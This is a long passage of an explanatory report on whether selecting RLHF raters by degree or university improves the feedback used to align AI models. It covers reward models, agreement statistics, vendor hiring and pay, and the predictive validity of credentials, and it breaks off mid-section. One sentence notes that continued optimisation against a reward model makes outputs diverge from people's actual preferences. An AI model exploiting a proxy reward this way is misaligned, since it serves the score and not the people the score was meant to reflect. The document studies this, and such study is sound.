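# Does selecting human raters by credentials improve the feedback used to align AI models?

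## How raters' judgements train a model, and what better feedback would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. This gives it grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, but it does not make the model helpful, and the model will also reproduce false or harmful patterns from that text. So companies pay people to write good answers and to compare the model's own answers, then train the model further on these answers and comparisons. These people are called annotators, labellers or, most generally, raters.

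Many companies recruit raters by credential, meaning a mark of standing that a person has before starting the task, such as a degree, a licence, a job title or the rank of their university. The reasoning is that better qualified people should give better feedback, which should make a better model. Whether this holds depends on how raters' judgements train the model and on what makes feedback better.

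### From a judgement to a trained model

The basic idea comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Reinforcement learning normally relies on a numerical reward from the environment, like the points in a video game, but nobody knows how to write down such a reward for most things people want from an AI system. In the 2017 method, a person picks the better of two short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and the system fits a reward function to many such choices.

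OpenAI later applied this to a general-purpose assistant, InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped train GPT-3 to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, still presents the method's three stages as the standard pipeline.

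It begins with demonstration data, answers that people write for the model to imitate. InstructGPT's training set had roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. Writing them is slow, though, and qualities like tact or harmlessness rarely have one correct wording. Judging which of two answers is better is usually much easier than writing a good one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook with the same title as the survey, calls this one of the core intuitions for why the method works.

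The next stage collects preference data, which are records of the answer a rater judged better. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

Engineers then train a reward model on these comparisons. This is a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, and its purpose is to predict which answers raters would favour. The Bradley-Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, links the numbers to the choices. If r_A and r_B are the rewards for answers A and B, then:

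P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(-1.5)), or about 82%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picks A, the penalty is only 0.20, and training barely changes the model. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 1.70, and training pulls the two scores closer together.

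Only the difference between the scores matters here. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, so preference data can show that A beats B without showing that either answer is good. Lambert makes a similar point about the raw data, where the chosen answer is often just the better of those shown and both may be wrong. Some interfaces let raters mark how much better an answer is, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain "A" or "B" before they train the reward model. A doctor who spots a dangerous dose and a student who slightly dislikes a phrase can therefore leave the same record.

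The formula also has a single r for everybody and no term for who did the judging, so the doctor's choice and the student's get equal weight. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had just one contractor label most comparisons for InstructGPT, so there was often no second opinion to average with. Under the standard method, the choice of raters therefore largely decides whose judgement the reward model will predict.

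In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 such answers, all scored by the reward model in place of the raters. The reward model is an imperfect substitute. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that, as this optimisation continued, people's actual preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions and eventually became negatively correlated with them. Engineers therefore usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to the version produced by the demonstration stage.

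Companies usually repeat this process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production systems as repeatedly updating the preference data and reward models. A newer variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. Other newer variants replace the rater, either with another language model that does the comparing (AI feedback) or with an automatic check, say of a mathematical answer (verifiable rewards). According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, and much of the other human work now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do. The work left for people is harder, which might be part of why credentials appeal to recruiters.

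### Four things that recruiters merge

A cardiologist who rates answers about heart medication might have a medical licence, which is a credential, an understanding of beta blockers, which is subject knowledge, and twenty years of treating patients, which is experience. Skill at rating is distinct from all three. It means reading both answers to the end, noticing the wrong dose in the fourth paragraph, following the written instructions over personal taste, and still doing so on the two-hundredth item. A recruiter can observe this skill only by giving someone rating tasks and checking the results.

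These often go together, so it is reasonable to use one as a rough proxy for the others, but a person can have one without another. A self-taught programmer who maintains a popular piece of software is a domain expert, meaning someone who knows the subject well, even without a diploma. Someone with a computer science degree from 1995 may know very little about the same software.

Research papers do not help much here, because "expert" means something different in nearly every one of them:

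- MultiPref is a dataset in which both experts and crowdworkers (raters from an open online platform, with no subject requirement) compared the same answers. Its experts, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes them, are people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. This is a credential that stands in for knowledge.
- *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce research on language models, required two of three things: a PhD or several publications, at least two recent first-author papers at top venues, and a record of reviewing or similar research standing. Reviewing is at least close to the job of judging other people's work. Still, none of the requirements is a test of the rating task.
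- *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, lists education, professional experience and familiarity with language models as separate requirements. The raters then received training, with good, bad and difficult sample texts for each criterion.
- In *REALM* (2026), a method for training on unreliable labels, "expertise" is one number per rater, which the training process estimates from the labels themselves. Diplomas have nothing to do with it.

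Ouyang and colleagues recruited InstructGPT's raters differently from all of these, with no degree requirement. They tested candidates on flagging sensitive text, ranking answers the way the researchers did, and writing careful replies to delicate prompts, and asked which topics or cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge. But of the 19 raters who answered a later survey, nearly nine in ten had at least an undergraduate degree, though none had a doctorate. So a pool can be highly educated even when nobody selects for degrees, and the gap in education between a "credentialed" and an "ordinary" pool may be smaller than the names suggest.

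Papers also report more about who the raters were than about how they were trained. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers gave some information on the raters' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but on their training for only 18.7%. Raters may have been trained even where a paper doesn't mention it, but readers often can't tell whether raters described as "experts" were taught the task. When the researchers coded a smaller set of papers by hand, expertise was one of the fields on which they agreed less, because the papers described it vaguely.

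### Three roles for a rater

A recruiter who could measure all four of these things perfectly would still need to know what the judgements are for before deciding whom to hire. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that raters can play three roles and that developers rarely make clear which they intend.

In the simplest role, extension, raters apply the designers' views about how a model should behave to new cases, because the designers have no time to rule on every one. For example, there is no correct answer to whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, and Coyne thinks the company is entitled to choose. The best rater is then whoever best predicts what the designers would say, and the designers can overrule raters who judge differently. A degree helps only to the extent that it makes raters judge like the designers. InstructGPT's raters mostly played this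 role. Ouyang and colleagues used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own labels when choosing raters, and they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as those of the raters and customers.

Raters can also supply evidence, telling the designers something they do not already know. Sometimes the evidence is about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right. Here Coyne thinks raters need "epistemic credentials", which cover first-hand knowledge and expertise of any kind, not just diplomas. This seems to be the best case for credentials in the ordinary sense too. Someone who does not know the right dose adds noise or repeats a popular mistake, and a recruiter can check a pharmacist's licence in a minute. But the licence is useful only as a sign of knowledge about doses, so it adds nothing if a ten-question test picks out the same people.

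At other times, raters' judgements are evidence of how opinion is spread across a community, for example on whether it would be offensive for the model to repeat the swear words in a popular song. Raters then act like respondents in a poll and need no special qualification. Coyne allows that some people may be unusually good at detecting what others think, but treats a roughly representative pool as the default.

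In the last role, authority, the raters settle a question themselves, a bit like a small legislature, instead of informing someone else's decision. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. One rater has no right to decide this for everyone, but a group might if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the designers have agreed to be bound by its decision. Excluding everyone without a degree undermines the group's claim to authority because it is no longer such a sample.

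Selecting raters by credentials can do harm even when every rater is careful, honest and well informed. In a made-up country, 35% of adults have a degree, and 70% of these graduates find a certain output acceptable, compared with 40% of everyone else. Across all adults, 50.5% find it acceptable, but a pool made up only of graduates will report 70%. Hiring more graduates will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to the country's view.

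The same approach carries over to how a company should check its raters' work:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What a degree requirement does | Is agreement between raters a good sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Little, unless the designers' views go with education | Yes, above all agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Helps if the degree tracks the knowledge | Usually |
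| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Skews the estimate if graduates think differently | No, real opinion varies |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Undermines the raters' standing | No |

However, knowledge about harm does not always come with formal qualifications. Coyne argues that people exposed to a harm are often the only ones who can foresee it, drawing on standpoint epistemology, the view that a person's social position affects what they are in a position to know. If so, even the factual role may call for a diverse pool of raters, though not a strictly proportional one.

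People can also disagree about which role fits which question. Coyne's political example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but still assigns it to authority, because refusing to answer raises issues of democratic legitimacy. Someone who puts accuracy first would call this a factual question and recruit people who know about elections. The disagreement depends on whether the raters are judging the answer or judging whether the model should give one.

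The more practical problem is that one comparison usually mixes several roles. A rater comparing two answers about a drug judges the dose, the tone and the strength of the warning in a single choice. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and instructions. This costs more, and Coyne concedes that it leaves open how much each dimension should count. (A single overall preference also weights the dimensions, but implicitly.) If comparisons do mix roles in this way, a degree requirement could improve the feedback about doses and distort the feedback about warnings within the same dataset.

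### Accuracy, agreement and representativeness

Accuracy is the share of a rater's judgements that match the right answer. It is the natural measure when judgements are used as evidence about facts, but it requires knowing the right answer, so companies often mix in gold questions, which have known answers. Most comparisons between two decent responses have no known right answer.

Inter-rater agreement needs no key, which probably explains some of its popularity. The simplest version is the percentage of items that get the same label from two raters. This can mislead, because two people who both say "correct" most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as:

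kappa = (P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Here are two imaginary raters who each marked the same 100 answers as correct or incorrect:

| | Rater 2: correct | Rater 2: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: correct | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater 1: incorrect | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

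They gave the same label to 80 answers, so P_o is 0.80. They would both say "correct" by chance 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both say "incorrect" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so P_e is 0.68. Kappa is then 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so their 80% agreement is fairly modest once chance is taken into account.

Kappa is undefined when both raters give every case the same label, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. This happened in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user. Two raters checked 400 cases and both marked every stated preference as still valid, so their kappa was undefined despite 100% agreement.

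The bigger problem is that raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Suppose that health authorities halve the recommended dose of a drug. Two doctors who trained before the change, and don't know about it, judge ten answers, five with the old dose and five with the new one. Both mark every old dose as correct and every new dose as incorrect. P_o is 1, P_e is 0.5 and kappa is 1, but their accuracy is zero. A third rater, who has no medical degree but reads the current leaflet, gets all ten right. This rater disagrees with both doctors on every item, so a company that drops raters for low agreement would drop the only accurate one.

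James argues that agreement shows raters apply a scheme consistently (reliability), but not that they are measuring the right thing (validity). Selecting raters by credential could widen the gap between reliability and validity, because people with the same training may share the same mistakes. James warns that homogeneous groups of experts can reach high agreement while amplifying shared biases. Tight deadlines can also raise agreement, because hurried people fall back on the same shortcuts.

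InstructGPT's raters who had passed the screening tests agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, who had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening aimed at sensitivity to harmful content and agreement with the researchers, so using agreement within each group to measure the quality of feedback would lead to the mistaken conclusion that screening made it worse.

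Representativeness is how closely a pool's judgements match those of the population whose views matter. In the made-up country above, the graduate pool differs from the population by almost 20 percentage points. Measuring representativeness requires first choosing the population, which could be a model's users, a country's adults or everyone the model affects. Matching a pool to census figures on age and education helps, but it is only an indirect check, since the aim is to match opinions.

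All of these measures assume that a rater's choice records a real judgement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that it often does not. They cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up an opinion on the spot. Real preferences tend to be stable over time and across different wordings of a question. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

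Consistency is not enough either, because raters can interpret the same instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently for months. Their disagreement then comes from the instructions, not their values. A degree offers no obvious protection against any of this. Ghafouri and colleagues note that sophisticated people can also lack stable views on questions they have never considered.

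### The comparison that would answer the question

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) comes closest so far to a direct test. It analyses the MultiPref data, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. Datasets in which both pools judge the same items are rare. Jha tried two others but could use neither, because in one no two raters judged the same item and the other had not kept individual raters' labels. But MultiPref's experts qualified through a graduate degree in the subject, so the data cannot separate the effect of the credential from that of knowledge. There is also no answer key, so a difference between the pools cannot show which one is right. Finally, the two experts on an item disagreed with each other about half the time, so two people per pool are too few to establish what experts as a group think about it.

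A better study would give two rater pools the same items, written instructions, training, time and hourly pay, and vary only the credential. James describes how payment schemes and deadlines change the quality of people's work, so if the credentialed raters earned more, any advantage might come from the money. The items should include some with known answers, to measure accuracy, and some contested ones for which a survey of the public exists, to measure representativeness. Each item would need several raters from each pool, and the researchers would have to keep every individual label. They could then train one reward model on each pool's labels and test both on new items.

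A study can't assign degrees at random, and people with degrees differ from people without them in many other ways. So every candidate should first take a test of subject knowledge and a short trial of the rating task, and nobody should be excluded because of their scores. Comparing the two pools as a whole shows what a company gains by filtering on degrees. Comparing people with and without degrees who had the same scores on both tests shows whether a degree provides any information that the tests don't. If the graduates do better overall but this second difference is close to zero, a company could drop the degree requirement, test everyone, and get the same accuracy from a much wider group of people.

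## How raters are recruited and filtered

AI developers often get human feedback through vendors, which find raters, pay them and manage the work. Three well-known vendors are Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which also runs a platform for raters called Outlier. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

Raters usually have to meet an advertised requirement, complete an application or interview, and pass some kind of test before their judgements are used to align a model. The vendor also sets a pay rate and can end the work if the results look bad. Only some of these steps involve a credential, and outsiders can't easily tell which one filters out the most people.

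### The advertised requirement

Some vendors select by university as well as by degree. Scale AI's *AI Training Specialist*, a job posting from 2024, was for "Tier 3" coders in the United States who would write and answer computer science questions and rank code written by AI models. Under "Examples of desirable expertise", it listed a computer science degree, finished or in progress, "at a selective institution", along with knowledge of a common programming language, fluent English and attention to detail. These were desirable rather than required, so a good programmer without the degree might still have been accepted. The company didn't define "selective".

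Mercor and a partner have described the universities they want raters to come from in different ways. Mercor's *Generalist Writing Expert*, from about January 2026, was for students and graduates of a "top 50 college", who would write prompts and answers and evaluate a model's responses for an unnamed AI lab. In *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, posted about six months later, Mercor asked for either master's-level study or a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" plus two to three years of experience. In *Generalist Expert (Train AI Models Part Time!)* (2026), a posting for Mercor, its partner hackajob preferred a degree from a "top-500 globally ranked university". None of these postings names a ranking or defines "prestigious".

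These are all jobs for generalists. The top-50 posting is probably the clearest example of selection by credential alone. It covers "general topics", so a historian and a chemist from the same college are equally eligible. A degree requirement for rating chemistry answers can at least stand in for knowledge of chemistry, but here the college can only be a sign of something broader, such as careful reading or clear writing.

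In October 2026, Mercor posted a listing on jobRxiv, *Mathematics Domain Expert*, for someone with a PhD, a faculty post or equivalent, and a strong publication record to look for gaps in proofs and write reference solutions. These credentials are also demanding, but they are much closer to the task, because research mathematicians already spend time checking other people's proofs.

For another generalist role, posted in about October 2025, Mercor required no particular degree or formal education, although the work also involved evaluating AI answers for accuracy and clarity. Outlier usually asks for at least "undergraduate-level expertise", which a self-taught person could arguably have, and it encourages people to apply even if they are unsure that they meet every requirement. But it prefers people who have or are studying for graduate degrees, and it advertises its pool as more than 900,000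 "MAs, PhDs, and college graduates".

### Applications and interviews

Next, an AI system often interviews the applicants. At Mercor, for example, people submit an application, an AI system interviews them about their area of expertise, and staff review the result (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*).

These interviews can be very short. For the MacBook role, Mercor planned a three-minute conversation to assess "research and reasoning skills", followed by a paid assessment. In another posting, *information technology (IT) analyst* on Job Bank, Mercor asked for a degree from a "reputable institution" and an AI-led interview of about 15 minutes. Successful candidates would then go straight to the project, with no separate test listed.

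An interview like this can probably show whether someone talks fluently about their field. It seems a poor test of rating skill, since a careful reader who gets nervous could do badly in the interview and still be a good rater.

The order of the steps also affects what a company learns about its applicants. Applicants for the top-50 writing job sent Mercor a CV and filled in a form about their academic background, and only the ones Mercor selected went on to a sample task. If Mercor rejected someone at the form stage because of their college, it never found out how well they would have done on the task. A company that gave everyone the sample task first would find out, but it would have to mark many more tasks.

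Applicants also describe their own credentials, and vendors publish little about how they check these claims. Outlier asks for a CV, a LinkedIn profile showing education and work history, and valid identification. It then verifies the person's identity and screens their skills. The identity check doesn't establish expertise, though the skill screening could, depending on its content. The application steps that Outlier lists don't include checking the diploma itself.

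### Qualification tests

The best descriptions of tests used to screen raters come from research teams that built early AI assistants. Most of these tests measured whether candidates judged answers the way the researchers did.

OpenAI recruited InstructGPT's raters through Scale AI and Upwork, a website for freelancers. Besides the 75% agreement cutoff, it set a cutoff of about 6 out of 7 for candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts. Both cutoffs were soft, and the team's final choice was partly subjective. But the researchers chose from anonymised results, so a candidate's name or university presumably played no part.

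*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic chose crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing rather than their comparisons of model answers. The researchers guessed that people who write well and have interesting conversations with a model would also be better judges of its answers. They mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and later found that the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

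*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a newer dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, counts Anthropic's data among early low-quality datasets, partly because of limited quality controls. The 63% figure supports this if the raters were supposed to extend the researchers' judgement to new cases. It is weaker evidence of low quality if they were supposed to show what ordinary people find helpful, because a handful of AI researchers are an odd standard for that.

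Meta had the most elaborate process of the four early projects. For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron and colleagues gave candidates four tests. The first was a timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and candidates needed 90% on its opening part to continue. Later tests covered sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing them. In one, candidates graded and ranked answers across 31 questions and had to match the Llama 2 team on more than 26 to pass. The first test measured general language skills, which a degree might also indicate, but the later ones were much closer to the work raters would do.

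*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a project on simulating human feedback with language models, used the simplest process. Five students who co-wrote the paper labelled a shared set of comparisons and picked 25 on which most of them agreed. Applicants then labelled the same 25, for the same pay as the real work, and the researchers hired the 16 whose labels best matched the students'.

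The researchers told raters in the written guidelines to decide using their own judgement and "your own preference", although they had already selected people whose taste was like that of five students. This is fine for a research project with modest aims, but it would be a mistake to read the resulting data as the preferences of people in general.

A test of 25 questions is also quite noisy. Suppose an applicant would agree with the authors 70% of the time over thousands of comparisons. The standard error of their score on 25 is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3/25, or about 9 percentage points, so they could easily score from 52% to 88%. Some of the 16 probably got in by luck, ahead of applicants who would agree with the authors more often.

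Vendors describe their current tests in less detail. Mercor used a sample task for the top-50 writing job and a paid assessment for the MacBook job. For the generalist role, which had no degree requirement, it used a short unpaid work trial in the format of its real projects. Those who did well became candidates for later paid work. This trial comes close to testing rating skill directly, but it also filters out people who can't afford to work unpaid.

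### Pay tiers

Pay tiers filter raters less directly. They affect who finds the work worth doing, and vendors may also use them to decide who gets which tasks. Pay can reflect factors other than expertise. Scale AI's Tier 3 rate averaged $50 an hour, but the actual rate depended on expertise, a skills assessment, location and the needs of the project, and PhDs might get more. Two people with the same degree and test score could therefore be paid different rates because they live in different places.

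Advertised pay also doesn't rise consistently with the credential. An older, undated Scale AI posting, *PhD Data Partner, Contract*, required a completed PhD and paid $50 an hour. This was the same as the average for Tier 3 coders, who could still be undergraduates.

| Recruiter | Work | Education | Advertised hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Evaluating AI answers | No degree required | $30 to $150 |
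| Mercor | Writing and comparing answers | Student or graduate of a "top 50 college" | $35 to $45 |
| Mercor | Research questions and answers | Master's study, or experience plus a "prestigious" bachelor's | $50 to $60 |
| Scale AI | Ranking code, writing questions | "Selective" computer science degree desirable | $50 on average |
| Scale AI | Writing and answering prompts | PhD required | $50 |

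The job with no degree requirement had the highest advertised maximum pay, probably because Mercor was recruiting for many projects at once. The jobs and dates differ, so this comparison can't fairly measure how a degree affects pay. Outlier advertises the same maximum, $50 an hour, for cardiology experts, mathematics experts and people who evaluate voice conversations in English.

Pay also depends a lot on the field and the vendor. Angelo found Mercor postings that ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Wang and colleagues treated fluency in a second language as a specialist qualification when they recruited raters for answers in languages other than English. A finance expert who can't read Korean can't judge an answer written in it. The low rate for bilingual raters more likely reflects the supply of bilingual people and what they could earn elsewhere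 than the quality of their judgements.

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's tally of advertised rates, shows an even wider range. On December 4, 2026, the rate for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Actual pay may differ, and the category mixes quite different jobs. Still, the same lawyer could apparently be offered much more on one platform than on another. A study that measures expertise by pay would treat much of this variation as differences in expertise.

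### Removal during the work

Researchers may discard a rater's judgements even after the rater passes the test. Dubois and colleagues kept comparing their 16 raters' judgements with GPT-4's. One rater agreed with GPT-4 only about 50% of the time, the rate expected from choosing at random between two answers, while human raters usually agreed with it about 65% of the time. The researchers stopped working with this rater and deleted the labels.

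It was probably right to flag raters who agreed with GPT-4 50% of the time, because that rate looks a lot like guessing. But the method would also flag a careful rater whose taste differed from GPT-4's. If a company applied it strictly, the remaining raters would be the ones who agree with an existing AI model, so the company could learn less from hiring people.

Other projects remove individual judgements as well as people. Wang and colleagues had three to five raters score each comparison from -3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and kept the three scores closest together. If five raters gave scores of 2, 2, 1, -2 and -3, the first three would remain, and their average of about 1.7 would round to 2. The two raters who preferred the first answer would not affect the result. If the three closest scores were still more than 2 points apart, the researchers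 dropped the comparison.

Removing outlying scores makes sense if the outliers misread the question, but an outlier can also be the only accurate rater. Strict recruitment therefore matters less than it seems to, because the other raters may still outvote a specialist who gets through it. Wang and colleagues credit both strict recruitment and the removal of outlying scores for the high agreement between their raters, so the two effects are hard to separate.

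The vendor Outlier also advertises "quality-based rewards" alongside its ordinary pay. These rewards could matter more than the entry rule if they depend on accuracy, or they could lead raters to agree with their reviewers.

### The shift towards specialists

In September 2025 xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, cut many of its generalist raters, whom it calls tutors. It told staff that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions", according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). The team's Slack channel shrank from more than 1,500 members to just over 1,000 within hours. xAI also announced that it would immediately expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, with openings across science, technology, engineering and mathematics, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*.

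xAI required staff to take skill tests in subjects such as coding, medicine and finance, according to AINews' *Elon Musk’s xAI Cuts 500 Data Annotation Jobs in Major Layoffs*. A generalist who knew a lot of medicine could at least in principle show it, so this wasn't purely a move from people without credentials to people with them.

xAI's later hiring was uneven. In March 2026 it was looking for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). But by June it had paused its hiring of specialists, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported. Earlier in the year it had recruited accountants, scientists and even comedians. There is no licence for being funny, so a comedian is a good example of a specialist whom a company has to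 choose by their work. A few days after news of the pause, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) put the number of experts on the team in the hundreds. Without a figure for how many specialists xAI had in September 2025, this can't show whether it achieved the tenfold increase.

For NVIDIA's dataset, Wang and colleagues collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters and set different entry rules by subject. Of the three specialist groups, only raters of science and mathematics answers needed a relevant degree. Raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and raters of answers in other languages had to be fluent in them. Raters of the general comparisons, which made up 46% of the total, had no comparable requirement.

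The rules may also have affected where the raters lived. In the general group, 57.3% of raters were in the United States, as were 58.9% in the science group. In the code group, which required job experience, only 25.3% were in the United States, with another 19.9% in India and 15.4% in Egypt. Scale AI recruited all three groups, so using different vendors doesn't explain the difference.

The workforce has changed since InstructGPT. Among the InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and only 17% were American. About 80% of the contractors Mercor hired in 2025 were based in the United States, according to figures the company gave Angelo. Nationality and location differ, and the InstructGPT survey had just 19 respondents, but the gap is very large.

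The evidence is thinner for the other big developers. Wang and colleagues name OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside xAI, as companies that still hire specialists, either directly or through vendors. This shows demand for specialists, but it doesn't show that developers have stopped using generalists. In 2026, Mercor's *Generalist Expert* still advertised a standing pool for generalists who want to train and evaluate models. Mercor asks for a top-university background for some of its generalist jobs, so a shift from generalists to specialists could even reduce selection by school if specialists are hired for their knowledge.

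### The reasons that buyers and vendors give

Wang and colleagues give the most careful argument for hiring specialists. They argue that raters need deep knowledge to judge model outputs because people now use language models for harder and more varied tasks, such as long debugging sessions. They add that leading developers keep paying for human specialists despite having the strongest models, which suggests that the data is valuable. The first point is plausible, but the second is weaker. The spending shows only that developers expect a benefit, and it doesn't distinguish the value of a specialist's degree from the value of their knowledge.

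Vendors have a more direct interest in the answer, so their statements are best read as commercial claims. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fortune that the opportunity lies in teaching models "judgment, nuance, and taste", as Angelo reports. Mercor recruits generalists by telling them that AI research teams need "careful human judgment they can't generate on their own".

Surge AI makes a similar pitch. Lenny's Newsletter advertises its podcast interview with the company's founder, Edwin Chen, *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*, as an explanation of how Surge passed $1 billion in revenue by "obsessing over quality", and why taste and human judgement shape which models lead the industry. (The newsletter discloses that its host may have invested in the companies discussed.) On this account, good raters have good taste and judgement, which a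 vendor could look for without requiring credentials.

But buyers can't judge raters' taste from a sales page the way they can recognize a university's name. Scale AI's 2026 page about its experts advertises "alumni of every Ivy League school, plus Stanford, MIT, and beyond", along with employees of more than 60% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. Eight people could make the Ivy League claim true, and about 300 could make the Fortune 500 claim true, in a pool that the same page puts at "millions". Readers can't tell from either claim what share of raters have these backgrounds, or whether those raters do the work any better.

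### What the companies do not disclose

The public postings omit most of the information needed to judge the filters. Mercor doesn't name the lab behind the top-50 job, so outsiders can't connect the requirement to a particular model. It's also unclear whether the lab asked for the requirement or Mercor added it to make the pool easier to sell.

The postings also don't show how strictly recruiters apply the listed criteria, so a "preferred" degree might decide nearly every application or hardly any. Recruiters don't publish how many people they reject at each step, how the AI interviewer scores answers, or the test's pass mark. Research papers are more open, but even Wang and colleagues, who list their raters' countries in detail, don't break those raters down by university.

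The recruiting pages contain no figures on how people with different credentials perform once they start. The vendors could easily collect these, because they have the applications, the test scores and the results of later checks. Mercor, for example, has hired some generalists to evaluate AI answers without asking for a degree, and others for overlapping work only from top-50 colleges. It could give both groups the same gold questions and compare their error rates.

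## How well credentials predict accurate judgement

A company that recruits raters by degree or university is predicting that those people will judge answers better. Psychologists who study hiring measure the accuracy of such predictions by predictive validity, the correlation between a selection signal and later performance on the task. A validity of 0 means people who score high on the signal do no better than anyone else, and a validity of 1 means the signal predicts performance perfectly.

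The benefit also depends on how strictly the company selects:

expected gain = validity × average standing of the people selected

Average standing is how far above the average applicant the selected people score on the signal. Both the standing and the gain are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people spread around the average. If the signal has a bell-shaped distribution, the top 10% of applicants stand about 1.75 standard deviations above the average. A company that hires only these people should expect them to be about 0.18 standard deviations better at the task than the average applicant if the validity is 0.1, and about 0.88 better if it is 0.5.

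Suppose applicants get 70% of gold questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Hiring the top 10% by credentials would raise expected accuracy to 71.4% if the validity of the credentials is 0.1, and to 77% if it is 0.5. Over 10,000 comparisons with a known right answer, that would mean 140 or 700 more correct judgements, respectively.

How well a credential such as "top 50 college" predicts accurate judgement matters more than how selective it is. If a signal has a validity of 0.5, the top half of applicants average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on that signal, and the expected gain in judgement from hiring them is 0.4 standard deviations. This is more than twice the gain from hiring the top 10% on a signal with a validity of 0.1, and it gives the company five times as many raters.

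The studies below tested scientists who estimated facts, academics who forecast experiments, employees, and students on business projects. None tested people who rate AI answers, so applying their findings to raters requires some argument.

### Scientists who expected to do well

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The experts ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience and more than 200 publications. After brief introductions, they privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions about the workshop's topic. The researchers defined each expert's status as the average rating from their peers. The experts then estimated between five and ten quantities from their own field,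 whose true values the researchers knew.

The participants largely agreed about who would do well. Correlations between people's ratings of themselves and their peers' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most were strangers and had spoken for about a minute each. Participants with more years of experience had higher status in every workshop.

But status was a poor guide to accuracy. In the first round of estimates, its correlation with the size of people's errors ranged from -0.39 to 0.22 across the workshops. (A negative number means higher-status people tended to be more accurate.) After the participants discussed the questions and estimated again, the correlations ranged from -0.47 to 0.12. None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant.

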